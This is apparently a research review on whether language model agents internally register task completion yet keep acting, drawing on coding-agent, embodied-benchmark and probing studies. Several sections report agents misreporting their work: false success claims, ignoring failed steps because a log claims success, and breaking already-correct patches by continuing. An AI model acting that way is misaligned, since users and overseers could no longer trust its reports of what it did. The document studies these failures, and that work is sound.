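# Action gating between internal decisions and executed outputs in language model agents

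## What a gate between decision and action would be

Action gating is the control of whether a prepared action goes ahead. The idea comes from neuroscience, where brain circuits can represent a movement but hold it back until a separate signal releases it. In the basal ganglia, this release works by disinhibition, which means lifting the suppression that held the movement back. Something similar might happen in language model agents, which are language models that run in a loop. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input. These agents often continue after the task is done. For example, coding agents sometimes keep working after they have produced a correct patch.

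Researchers can sometimes read from a model's internal state that the task is complete while the agent is still working. A gate would explain this if the model has registered completion and a separate mechanism keeps that information from reaching the output. Other, more ordinary explanations are just as plausible. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how an agent produces an action and how its run ends.

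### From text to action

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each token position as a residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. Attention layers move information between token positions, while the MLP layers between them work on each position separately. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. But each layer reads only certain directions of the vector, so a fact can be present in the stream and have little effect on later computation.

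After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts the logits to probabilities, samples one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to produce the next.

Some of the resulting text is a tool call, a request to run a command or open a file. The model cannot execute anything itself. The scaffold, the program around the model, detects the call, runs it and adds the result to the model's input. In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then reports the fix in a sentence of plain text, and the scaffold ends the run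 because this output contains no tool call. If the model had requested another test run instead, the scaffold would have executed it and continued the loop, even though the tests had already passed.

### How a run ends

GitHub's *The agent loop*, which documents the company's Copilot command-line agent, describes the program's role as "purely mechanical" and says the model decides when to stop. OpenAI's *Running agents* gives much the same rule, in which the program executes any tool calls and continues, then returns a result once there is a final answer and no more tool work.

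Many developers build on frameworks, ready-made scaffolds that they adapt to their own tasks. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) looked at how seventeen widely used frameworks determine whether to continue. In thirteen of them, normal stopping depends on a signal that the model generates.

| What ends a normal run | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| An output with no tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangChain, LangGraph's prebuilt agent, Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
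| A call to a dedicated finishing tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT (classic) |
| A marker in the model's text | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| A model signal of undocumented form | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| State or a counter that the program keeps | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify, Semantic Kernel |
| No documented rule for normal completion | CrewAI |

Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage rather than sampling them, so the count cannot be generalized to deployed agents. Several frameworks also cap the number of turns or the money spent, which limits the run but does not check whether the work is finished.

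In most of these systems, the model stops by producing an output: a submission, a completion call or a reply with no tool call. This stop action has to score higher than every other continuation when the model produces it. The useful measure is the margin, the difference in logit or log probability between the stop action and its alternatives.

A stop action is also poor evidence that the model registered completion. In one test by Wang and colleagues, where a reply without a tool call returned control to the user, 45.5% of runs stalled because the model wrote text when it needed to act. OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, gives any text-only reply the status "finished", although it has a separate status for stuck agents. Continued action can also mislead, because a scaffold can prolong a run by itself. When GitHub's agent works unattended and its loop ends without a completion call,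 the program inserts a message telling the model that it has not yet marked the task as complete, then restarts the loop. Researchers have to rule out such prompting before they attribute continued action to something inside the model.

### Reading and editing internal states

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs. If a probe can detect from the activations that the task is done, the model has a completion representation. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the activations and observe how the output changes. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a component, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average, to test whether the behaviour depends on it.

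Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher can save activations from the same sentence about the Louvre, copy some of them into the Colosseum run and see whether the answer moves towards "Paris". Copying from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary for it.

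Probes alone cannot answer such questions. A probe finds whatever pattern in the activations predicts its target, but the rest of the network may not use that pattern. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Ravichander and colleagues that a probe can score highly on properties the model does not need for its task.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what causes the output in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model, when it was instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They used an existing truth probe and split the model's activations into thousands of features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a few active components. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the answer on 13 to 27% of statements. Ablating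 features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, compared with 1% for random features, even though it changed the probe's reading the most. On data not used to rank the features, the difference shrank to 12.2% versus 8.5%, so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with a key and a locked door. A readout from the last twelve tokens of its reasoning could estimate how settled the model was on a move, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Steering at those tokens towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random direction. Pasting in the whole twelve-token state from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues caution that the model may still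 use the information and that only these particular edits failed to control the action. The comparison is also a little loose, because the readout measured how settled the choice was, while the steering tried to change the choice itself.

### The gate and its rivals

A gate is a mechanism, separate from the content of a decision, that determines whether that content reaches the output. The content is released when it reaches the output. When an agent decides to stop, for example, the content is "the task is done". If the gate stayed closed, that content would still be readable inside the model, but the agent would keep issuing tool calls.

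Transformers, the networks behind these models, have components that could form such a gate. Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention layer chooses which positions to move information from completely separately from what information it moves. A completion signal could therefore stay at one token position until some condition directed attention to it. They also found hints that some components erase information from the residual stream, possibly only in certain cases. But attention constantly routes information of all kinds, so the word "gate" would explain nothing if it covered every attention pattern. The claim about stopping requires a particular mechanism that holds back specific content.

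It also has to do better than four rivals.

The simplest explanation for an agent continuing is that it has no internal representation of the task being done, so a gate would have nothing to release.

Weak coupling means that the information is present but has little causal effect on the action. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) observed behaviour that looks like this in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*. Their agents had to carry out each step of a procurement project once, and the user sometimes mentioned a finished step again without asking for a repeat. In one episode, a Qwen3-235B agent with an accurate checklist replied that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist", then booked it a second time. Without step-by-step reasoning, this model completed 38% of episodes without error when given only the transcript and 55% with the checklist. An explicit instruction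 at each turn raised that to 84%, and a program that blocked wrong bookings raised it to 98%. The agent's failure to act on information it had just stated fits weak coupling and a closed gate equally well.

A strong competing tendency to continue differs from a gate because the completion signal still reaches the output at full strength. It is outweighed there by a stronger influence, such as a habit from training or an instruction in the prompt to keep working.

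Finally, checking is sometimes justified. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its patch works, a wrong submission is as bad as 20 extra steps, and one step of checking would catch any fault. The expected loss from submitting now is 2 steps and checking takes 1, so the agent should check. At 99% certainty, the expected loss falls to 0.2 steps, and the agent should submit without checking.

Justified checking is easy to mistake for a failure to register that a task is complete. Wang and colleagues required customer-service agents to end each message with a tag naming the stage of the task. GPT-6 Astra named the right stage at all 726 mid-task checkpoints but at only 48.1% of 135 checkpoints after completion, where its errors all named an earlier stage. The model may have been waiting for confirmation, since, excluding tasks that end in a transfer to a human, it reported completion at none of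 the 42 checkpoints where the customer had not yet indicated that the problem was solved. Wang and colleagues detected confirmation by keywords and do not claim that caution caused the errors.

### A toy formula

A small formula makes the differences easier to see. It is an illustration and describes no real network:

m = g·k·c − b

Here m is the stopping margin, which is positive when the stop action beats the best alternative. c is the strength of the completion signal, and k is the coupling, or the signal's weight at the output. The gate g runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), and b is the bias to continue.

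| Case | g | k | b | m with c = 1 | m with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open gate | 1 | 4 | 2 | +2 | +6 |
| Nearly closed gate | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Weak coupling | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Strong tendency to continue | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 | +3 |

If stopping and continuing are the only two options and the software samples from the unmodified probabilities, a margin of +2 gives an 88% chance of stopping at that step, and a margin of −1.6 gives a 17% chance. Doubling the completion signal raises the chance only from 17% to 23% when the gate is nearly closed, but from 27% to 95% when the obstacle is a strong tendency to continue. Steering along the completion direction can therefore distinguish a strong bias from a closed gate, if the steering works as intended. With no completion representation, c is 0 and the margin stays at −2 (for b = 2) regardless of the gate and the coupling.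 Justified checking has no separate row because it would appear as a c that is still low, or as a b that drops once the check finds no problems.

The two middle rows are identical because the output depends on g and k only through their product. A gate at 0.1 with a coupling of 4 behaves exactly like an open gate with a coupling of 0.4, and changing the completion signal c cannot distinguish them. This is the main difficulty for any claim of gating. A condition that opens the gate would distinguish them. If some event leaves c unchanged but raises the effect of each unit of c on the margin from 0.4 to 4, then something was holding the signal back, since no event does this under plain weak coupling.

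An event changes the gate only if it changes how much each unit of signal affects the margin. A change in the margin alone is not enough to show this, because an event could also raise the margin from −1.6 to +2 by lowering the bias from 2 to −1.6 while the gate stays at 0.1. Doubling the signal afterwards would then raise the margin only to +2.4, compared with +6 if the gate were open.

### What would count as evidence

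Four tests follow for any proposed gate.

The content of the decision has to be present in the model's internal state. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of yes-or-no questions about causes, sets a usefully strict standard for showing this. The readout must recover the answer, it must give the opposite answer on a matched example where the facts differ, and control directions must do no better than chance. For a decision that a task is complete, the matched examples could be two transcripts that differ only in whether the last test passed. It also helps to read the state through the model's own output matrix. According to *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), this avoids the objection that a trained probe extracts information the model cannot use. In that study's syntax task, a probe read the answer perfectly from a 14-billion-parameter model, while the output-matrix reading and the model's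 behaviour were both 79.2% accurate.

If there is a gate, the content alone must not be enough to produce the action. Heimersheim and Nanda work through a circuit in which component C is active only if A and B both are. In a run that lacks both, restoring only A or only B does not activate C. A gate has this structure, so steering may fail because the gate is closed, but it may also fail because the direction was badly chosen. Changing the signal and the supposed gate together is more informative. In the toy formula with k = 4 and b = 2, the margin is −2 when there is no signal and the gate is at 0.1. Adding only the signal raises the margin by 0.4, opening only the gate leaves it unchanged, and doing both raises it by 4. Researchers need to measure the margin and not just whether the agent stopped, because two contributions that add together can also cross the threshold only when both are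 present.

A gate requires a separate component that controls whether a decision leads to action. If a component holds back the signal that a task is complete, ablating it should make the agent stop when the task is done, while a probe should still detect completion as before. If the same ablation makes the agent stop halfway through a task, the component was probably just increasing the tendency to continue. An ablation that has no effect does not rule out a gate, because other components sometimes compensate for the ablated one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where this backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A patch that changes the output can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how the patched direction can combine two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs but has no downstream effect and another that produces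 the effect.

Release must also depend on an identifiable condition, such as a passing test or the user's confirmation. Without one, saying "the gate was closed" only restates that the agent continued.

All of this is harder in long agent runs than in single sentences. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, note that patching needs a fixed baseline, whereas an agent's context grows and its environment changes with every action. A failure may also appear well after the step that caused it. They tried to correct a web agent that kept referring to page elements that did not exist, and their best combination of edits fixed 8.9% of the faulty actions and broke 2.4% of the good ones. They conclude that the computation was spread across many components. If stopping works the same way, a search for a single gating component could find nothing even though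 the completion signal is released only under some condition.

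## Agents that finish a task and go on working

An agent that continues after finishing a task can spoil its own work. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of blind computer users, describes an agent that created a new sheet in Excel but did not output "done", the word that ends a run in the study's system. The agent kept activating the same control and added more sheets. Across five models, agents failed to end the run properly in 410 of 2,148 partly completed tasks (19.1%). That figure also includes agents that stopped too early or repeated a useless action, so it does not measure how often agents continue after success.

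To measure whether an agent goes on working after it finishes a task, researchers need to know when the task was done without relying on the agent's own account. Two groups did this in 2026, one with hidden tests for code and the other with the hidden state of a simulated house.

### Steps after the first correct patch

*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) studied coding agents on SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks made from real bug reports. The agent receives a report and the project's code, edits the code and submits its changes as a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent never sees.

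Cim and colleagues placed a logging program between the agent and the model. Before each request reached the model, the program saved the difference between the current code and the original as a patch. After the run, the researchers used the official tests to check every distinct patch in isolated containers. The agent received none of the results, so the measurement could not change its behaviour.

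The termination lag is S − F, where F is the first step with a passing patch and S is the step at which the agent stops. Dividing the lag by S gives it as a share of the run. The main results cover two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, on 500 Python tasks (Verified) and 300 tasks in nine languages (Multilingual). All figures except the share of tasks solved are medians over runs that ended with a correct patch.

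| Model and benchmark | Tasks solved | First correct patch (step) | Final step | Lag (steps) | Lag as share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 43.8% | 30 | 48 | 16 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 22.3% | 34 | 54 | 18 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 56.0% | 38 | 95 | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48.0% | 50 | 108 | 56 | 54% |

For Laguna-XS.2 on Verified, the median step of the first correct patch is 38 and the median final step is 95. A run with these values has a lag of 95 − 38 = 57 steps, or 60% of the run. The median lag in this row matches that subtraction, but the difference between two medians need not equal the median lag. For Qwen3-Coder on Verified, the medians differ by 48 − 30 = 18 steps, while the median lag is 16.

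Commercial models also kept working after finishing the task, though for fewer steps. The median lag on Verified was 10 steps (54% of the run) for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 6 steps (36%) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The scaffold made little difference in the one comparison available. Qwen3-Coder's lag took up 35% of the run in OpenHands and 37% in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler scaffold that offers only a command line. The model seems to matter more, since Laguna-XS.2 continued for more than three times as many steps as Qwen3-Coder on the same tasks in the same scaffold, but Laguna-XS.2 also had a larger budget (250 steps compared with 100).

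After the first correct patch, 48 to 63% of the agents' steps were verification, which includes running existing tests, writing new ones and building the project. Another 15 to 29% were for reading files and searching the code. Further edits to the source code made up only 2 to 6% of steps, except for Seed-OSS-36B on the harder SWE-bench Pro, where they reached 19%.

In 61 to 96% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the patch stayed correct to the end. In some of the others, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it. This happened in 31% of the runs where Laguna-XS.2 reached a correct patch on Multilingual. In 1 to 8% of runs that reached a correct patch, the agent broke it and ended with an incorrect one, so the benchmark counts the run as a failure even though the agent had solved the task earlier.

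Cim and colleagues ran each task only once, and they counted steps rather than calculating their cost. Late steps tend to cost more because the model processes a longer context. For Laguna-XS.2 on Verified, the context grew by a median of 78% between the first correct patch and the end of the run.

### When more checking is reasonable

The agent cannot see the benchmark's tests, so it cannot know at step F that its patch passes them. In 82% of the Qwen3-Coder runs on Verified that reached a correct patch, the agent's first source edit was already correct, so the lag began before the agent had tried its fix. A sensible agent would still take at least two more steps, one to run a test and one to submit.

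There is also good reason to doubt the patch. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of the Verified tasks, so going by that rate alone, a finished patch is more likely to be wrong than right.

Termination lag measures the downside of checking but leaves out most of the benefit. Once a patch passes the hidden tests, more work cannot improve its score but can break it. The benefit comes in runs where the first patch was wrong and the agent went on to fix it. If agents always submitted after their first source edit, then among the runs that reached a correct patch, they would lose 18% for Qwen3-Coder on Verified, 52% for Laguna-XS.2 on Multilingual and 62% for Seed-OSS-36B on Pro. By continuing, the agents lost 1%, 8% and 4% of those runs respectively. The rule is cruder than anything a developer would use, since some first edits were probably just the beginning of a longer change, but it shows why agents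 should not stop at the first plausible patch.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on whether the checks find faults. Let q be the probability that the patch is wrong, r the probability that further checking finds and repairs the fault, and L the number of extra steps that would be as bad as a wrong submission. Checking for n steps is worthwhile if q·r·L is greater than n. With q = 0.5 and r = 0.2, Qwen3-Coder's 16 extra steps are worthwhile if L is greater than 160. With the same values, Laguna-XS.2's 57 steps are worthwhile only if L is greater than 570. If r is close to zero, neither agent's extra steps are worthwhile for any realistic L.

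Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, found that r can be very low. An agent that misunderstands a bug report may write a test with the same misunderstanding, so the wrong patch passes. Before they trained their model to write better tests, only 26.8% of the patches its tests accepted were correct, though this percentage depends partly on how many correct patches were in the set. They also had the agent audit its own work repeatedly. Between 78 and 85% of the audits led to no change in the code. With repeated audits, the agent solved 36.8% of 500 tasks, compared with 37.8% for a single attempt, and used about 4.6 times as many steps.

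Checks work better when they can distinguish a correct patch from an incorrect one. In one procedure, Mohsin and colleagues ran each test on both the original and the patched code, and did not count tests that passed on both. Combined with a search over different places and ways to edit, this procedure solved 52.8% of the tasks, compared with 46.8% for eight independent samples.

The argument from hidden tests therefore justifies some of the lag, and probably most of it when the agent has not yet run a meaningful test. The argument is much weaker when the agent repeats a test it has already passed. Cim and colleagues count both kinds of step as verification, so their results do not show how much of the lag was reasonable.

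### Reaching a goal without reporting it

In a simulated house, the agent can often see the result of its action in the next image, which removes some of the uncertainty that hidden tests create. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark of 1,000 such episodes. The tasks include clicking on a visible object, walking up to a target, checking whether something is open or closed, and moving objects around. The agent receives one first-person image per step and no signal that an action has worked. It must end the episode with a report, such as "success" or "open", which a program compares with the hidden state of the house.

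VIGIL gives each episode two scores. W is 1 if the goal condition holds when the episode ends, whether or not the agent reports it. B is 1 if the condition holds and the agent's last action is a report that matches it. Averaged over episodes, W − B is the share in which the condition held at the end but the agent did not finish with a correct report. W depends only on the final state, so an agent told to turn on a lamp scores 0 if it turns the lamp on and later turns it off again.

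Doubao-Seed-1.8, a closed model, and InternVL3.5-38B, an open-weight model, had almost the same W (40.4% and 39.9%), but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. Doubao-Seed-1.8 therefore correctly reported 92% of the goals it reached, and InternVL3.5-38B only 44%. The contrast was largest in one of the simplest tasks, clicking on the correct visible object. InternVL3.5-38B met the goal in 79.2% of these episodes and correctly reported it in 16.0%, while Doubao-Seed-1.8 met it in 76.8% and correctly reported it in 75.2%.

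InternVL3.5-38B met the goal in 399 episodes, and in 201 of these it used all its steps without giving a report. Most of its actions after reaching the goal were navigation commands. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best model in the main comparison, mostly issued a report at that point.

In VIGIL, agents tended to report almost at once or not at all. Models that reported correctly did so an average of 0.9 to 1.9 steps after first meeting the goal, whereas the coding agents usually stopped eventually but took many steps. A release mechanism that sometimes fails would produce the VIGIL pattern, but so would a model that sometimes does not notice it has reached the goal. Step limits of 5 to 40 also cut off any agent that would have reported late.

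A small gap is not necessarily a good sign, because a model that reports success early has little time to drift after reaching a goal. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 4.1 points, but 69.9% of its episodes ended in a false report. Across the ten models in the main comparison, 65 to 88% of false success claims came when the agent had made no progress.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether agents failed to report because obstacles had used up their steps. After each action, they told the agent whether its path was blocked and whether it was too far away to interact with the object. Neither signal showed whether the agent had reached the goal.

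| Model | Change in W | Change in B | Change in false reports | Change in episodes with no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | +4.0 | −17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

*All changes are in percentage points.*

The feedback helped Doubao-Seed-1.8 reach more goals, and it reported them as reliably as before. For Qwen3.6-27B, B rose more than W, so obstacles probably explained some of its missing reports. Claude Sonnet 4 made far fewer false reports but ran out of steps more often, and its score barely changed. InternVL3.5-38B ran into blocked paths 7.38 times per episode instead of 11.94, but it failed to report about as often as before, so navigation trouble was not its main problem.

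None of this shows what happened inside the models, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. InternVL3.5-38B may have recognised the goal in the images without acting on it, or it may never have recognised it.

### Four meanings of "done"

Studies of stopping often use "done" for four different things. Take an agent fixing a bug:

- The task is done when the patch is correct, which in these experiments means that it passes the hidden tests.
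- The agent has evidence of this when something in its context supports it, such as a test that failed before the edit and passes afterwards.
- The agent's activations encode completion when a probe can distinguish a finished state from an unfinished one.
- The agent treats the task as finished when it produces the stop action.

A task can be finished, the agent can have evidence that it is finished, and the agent can treat it as finished, and any of these can occur without the others. If an agent's first edit is correct but nobody has tested it, the task is finished but there is no evidence of it. A weak test can also pass on a wrong patch, which gives the agent evidence that an unfinished task is finished. When a model in VIGIL reported success after making no progress, it treated an unfinished task as finished.

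A task can be finished before the agent begins. Real bug reports sometimes describe problems that developers have already fixed, so in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues built a benchmark of 200 coding tasks that require no change to the code. The agent should leave the code alone, but it can learn this only by investigating.

A gate could explain why an agent keeps working after finishing a task only if the agent has evidence that the task is done and its activations encode this. *Termination Lag* and VIGIL establish that the task is done and record whether the agent stops, but they do not test what the activations encode.

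### Can probes read correctness?

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, looked for this information in two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. They collected 22,714 runs on 1,231 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Pro, with up to ten runs per task. After every edit, they ran the benchmark's tests on the code. They then labeled each generated token "passing" or "failing" according to the test result for the most recent edit.

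They saved the residual stream at every fifth token and trained linear probes on five of the 40 layers. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. They evaluated the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing state gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The probes reached an AUC of up to 0.83 for Qwen3.6 and 0.73 for Laguna-XS.2 on Verified. All runs of a task were in the same split, so a probe could not succeed by memorising tasks from its training data. Probes trained on shuffled labels had an AUC of 0.50. When Silva and colleagues trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on the other, the AUC for full or partial correctness was still 0.63 to 0.78. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and slightly weaker in the last.

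These controls show that the activations contain information related to correctness, but not that the probes detect the moment of completion. Every run starts with code that fails the tests, so a probe that detected only whether the agent had made an edit, or how long it had been working, could also score above chance. Shuffling the labels does not rule this out, because it also breaks the link between passing and these cues.

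In Silva and colleagues' main result, probes could predict whether the code would pass about 25 steps later, before the agent had written the relevant edits. For Laguna-XS.2 on Verified, the AUC fell from about 0.77 for the current code to about 0.55 at 25 steps ahead. This steep fall suggests much of the signal concerns the present code. But whatever predicts success 25 steps in advance cannot be a record that the task is complete. It may reflect how easy the task is.

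Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how much task difficulty can inflate a failure predictor's score. In one of their examples, an agent tries to fix two bugs ten times each, and succeeds nine times on the first and once on the second. A predictor that scores each run with its task's average failure rate, using no information from the run itself, gets an AUC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Its AUC within either task is 0.50, because it gives every run of that task the same score.

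They reanalysed the Verified runs that Silva and colleagues had collected to predict whether a run would eventually succeed. More than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the overall AUC were between different tasks. When they compared only runs of the same task, hidden-state probes predicted the outcome weakly early in the run, though predictions in general improved later. These results are compatible with those of Silva and colleagues, who read whether the current code passes rather than predicting the final result. However, Silva and colleagues' AUC also pools many tasks, so some of it could come from differences in task difficulty. A stricter test would compare the probe's output just before and just after the correct edit in a single run, and do the same for failed edits.

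Other probes of agents have similar limits. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success from a model's activations, averaged over all the actions in a run except the final submission. The AUC was 0.65 to 0.84 in three kinds of coding task, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the model's output probabilities. This average cannot show when the task was completed. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, labelled individual steps by how much reward the agent could expect from there on, so a promising early step also counts as a success.

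Silva and colleagues leave open whether the agent uses the information, and suggest steering along the probe's direction as the next test.

### Evidence that the output misses

*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) compared what a model's activations encode with what the model then does, but for the opposite error, in which it stops or moves on too soon. The paper studied decision models, which choose among fixed options such as "stop" and "continue" in a single pass, which takes less computation than writing out an answer. The input contains a goal, a record of what the agent has done and the current observation. If an action fails silently, the record and the observation disagree. In one example, the agent has turned on the Wi-Fi according to the record, but the screen shows it switched off. The model gave stopping a probability of 0.65, while a probe on its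 middle layers put the probability that the step had worked at 0.00.

The researchers built 1,235 decision points from Android phone screens, the text-based household game ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop. Each came in five versions that varied the observation, the logged action and an explicit claim of success. When a step had failed but the record contained a claim of success, the four models tested in all three settings stopped, moved on or bought the product in 53 to 100% of cases.

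Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested whether the models had registered the failure by comparing cases in which the record always claimed success and only the observation differed. On phones, the output score of the three open models separated successful from failed steps with an AUC of 0.51 to 0.61, close to chance. Linear probes reached 0.74 to 0.79 on apps absent from their training data. In ALFWorld and WebShop, the probes separated the steps perfectly, but so did a simple classifier that read only the input text, because a failed action leaves an obvious trace such as "Nothing happens." The phone result is more informative because the probes reached 0.77 to 0.80 over all cases, while a text classifier reached 0.59.

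Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used activation patching to find roughly where the record gained influence in decider-4b, a 32-layer model. They patched the decision position between versions of the same case. At layer 24, patching restored 60% of the observation's effect on phones, but only 25% of the false claim's effect. By layer 30, it restored 62% of the false claim's effect. The evidence of failure reached the decision position first, and the record came to dominate in the last layers.

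A strong competing influence explains most of this behavior, although it could look as if a gate is blocking the observation. The model combines two pieces of evidence and gives more weight to the wrong one. On phones, the screen also has only a weak effect on the decision to stop. In decider-4b, replacing a failed screen with a successful one raised the log probability of stopping by just 0.05, even with no claim of success in the record, although a probe could distinguish the two screens.

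The ALFWorld results come closer to what a gate predicts, because the effect of the same evidence depended on a separate condition. For decider-4b, changing the observation from failure to success raised the log probability of moving on by 1.19 without the false claim and by only 0.24 with it. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so the log probability of an option already at 0.79 can rise by only about 0.24, however strong the new evidence is. The false claim had already made moving on very likely, so the smaller effect may just reflect this limit. Measuring the margin between moving on and its alternatives would show whether it does, because the margin has no such limit.

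The probes also transferred poorly. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues trained one on synthetic phone screens, and it reached an AUC of only 0.63 on real ones. They then used probes to veto decisions in a live WebShop agent. A probe trained on constructed examples vetoed 95% of purchases and lowered the agent's success rate from 8.5% to 2.5%. A probe trained on 480 states from the agent's own runs on other goals raised the rate from 8.5% to 13.5%. The first probe failed because the live records, unlike the constructed examples, contained a written thought at every step, and their sequences of pages were also different. A completion probe trained on short examples may fail on long runs for the same reason.

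### Completion and continued action in the same runs

No published study appears to have tracked both an agent's internal representation that its task is complete and whether the agent kept acting afterward in the same runs. The main studies each cover part of the question.

| Study | Is the task or step done? | Does the agent have evidence? | Do activations encode it? | Does the agent stop or commit? |
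|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cim and colleagues | Yes, by hidden tests | Not measured | Not measured | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, by hidden state | Images available, but recognition not measured | Not measured | Yes |
| Silva and colleagues | Yes, by hidden tests | Not measured | Yes | Not measured |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Yes, for the last step | Yes, varied by design | Yes | Yes, in single decisions |

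*"Yes" means that the study measured the item.*

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues come closest to studying this problem, but their probes detect whether the last step worked, and they study agents that commit too early. Continuing after success is a different error, and the two may not share a mechanism.

In *TACT*, Sui, Chen and colleagues (2026) label coding agents' steps as overthinking when the agent goes over information it already has, or as overacting when it makes tool calls without taking in recent results. They then steer the residual stream to reduce both. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) reports that fixed versions of this steering improve results on coding benchmarks by 2 to 7% over no steering. Unnecessary action therefore seems to respond to changes in the activations. But neither label depends on whether the task is complete, and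 an agent can overact long before it has a correct patch.

*Polished but Unresolved* (2026) probes Qwen3-14B at the points where the agent either submits or continues, which is the right place to look. The probe targets a late-stage "pressure" state, defined partly by whether the agent is already justified in submitting. It can show that this state is recognisable in the activations, but not that the activations represent the task as complete while the agent continues.

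Researchers could probably run the missing test on existing data. Silva and colleagues have published their runs, including those of Laguna-XS.2 on SWE-bench Verified. That combination had the longest lag as a share of the run in *Termination Lag*, which used a different scaffold. Silva and colleagues know when the code first passed in each run and when the agent stopped. Researchers could train a probe to distinguish finished from unfinished states within the same task, then track its output through the steps after the code first passed.

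The timing of the reading would help separate the explanations. If the reading stayed low until just before the agent submitted, the model had not registered completion earlier. If it rose gradually with each successful check and the agent submitted at about the same level each time, the extra steps would look like justified checking. A gate would be a serious candidate if the reading rose after the first convincing test and stayed high for dozens of steps, and the agent stopped only after a further event, such as a last look at its changes. To rule out weak coupling and a strong tendency to continue, researchers would still need to show that the event increased the effect of the completion signal on the stopping margin.

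## How the basal ganglia release an action by lifting inhibition

The basal ganglia are connected clusters of neurons deep in the brain of every vertebrate. Parkinson's disease and Huntington's disease both affect them, but Parkinson's makes movements hard to start, while Huntington's causes sudden movements that people cannot control. Stimulating neurons in the basal ganglia can evoke a movement at once, yet damage there does not prevent movement. According to Humphries and Gurney's *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, researchers had come to favour the explanation by the late 1990s that the basal ganglia select movements but do not initiate them.

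If this is right, one part of the brain produces the content of an action and another controls its release, as a gate requires.

### Inhibition that is on by default

Neurons affect each other through brief electrical pulses called spikes. An excitatory neuron makes its targets more likely to spike, and an inhibitory neuron makes its targets less likely to spike.

Commands for movement originate in many parts of the brain, including the cortex (its folded outer layer) and the brainstem (which joins it to the spinal cord). According to Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, the systems that generate these commands connect directly to the motor centres. Many of the fibres carrying these commands also have thinner branches to the basal ganglia, so the basal ganglia seem to receive a copy of each command.

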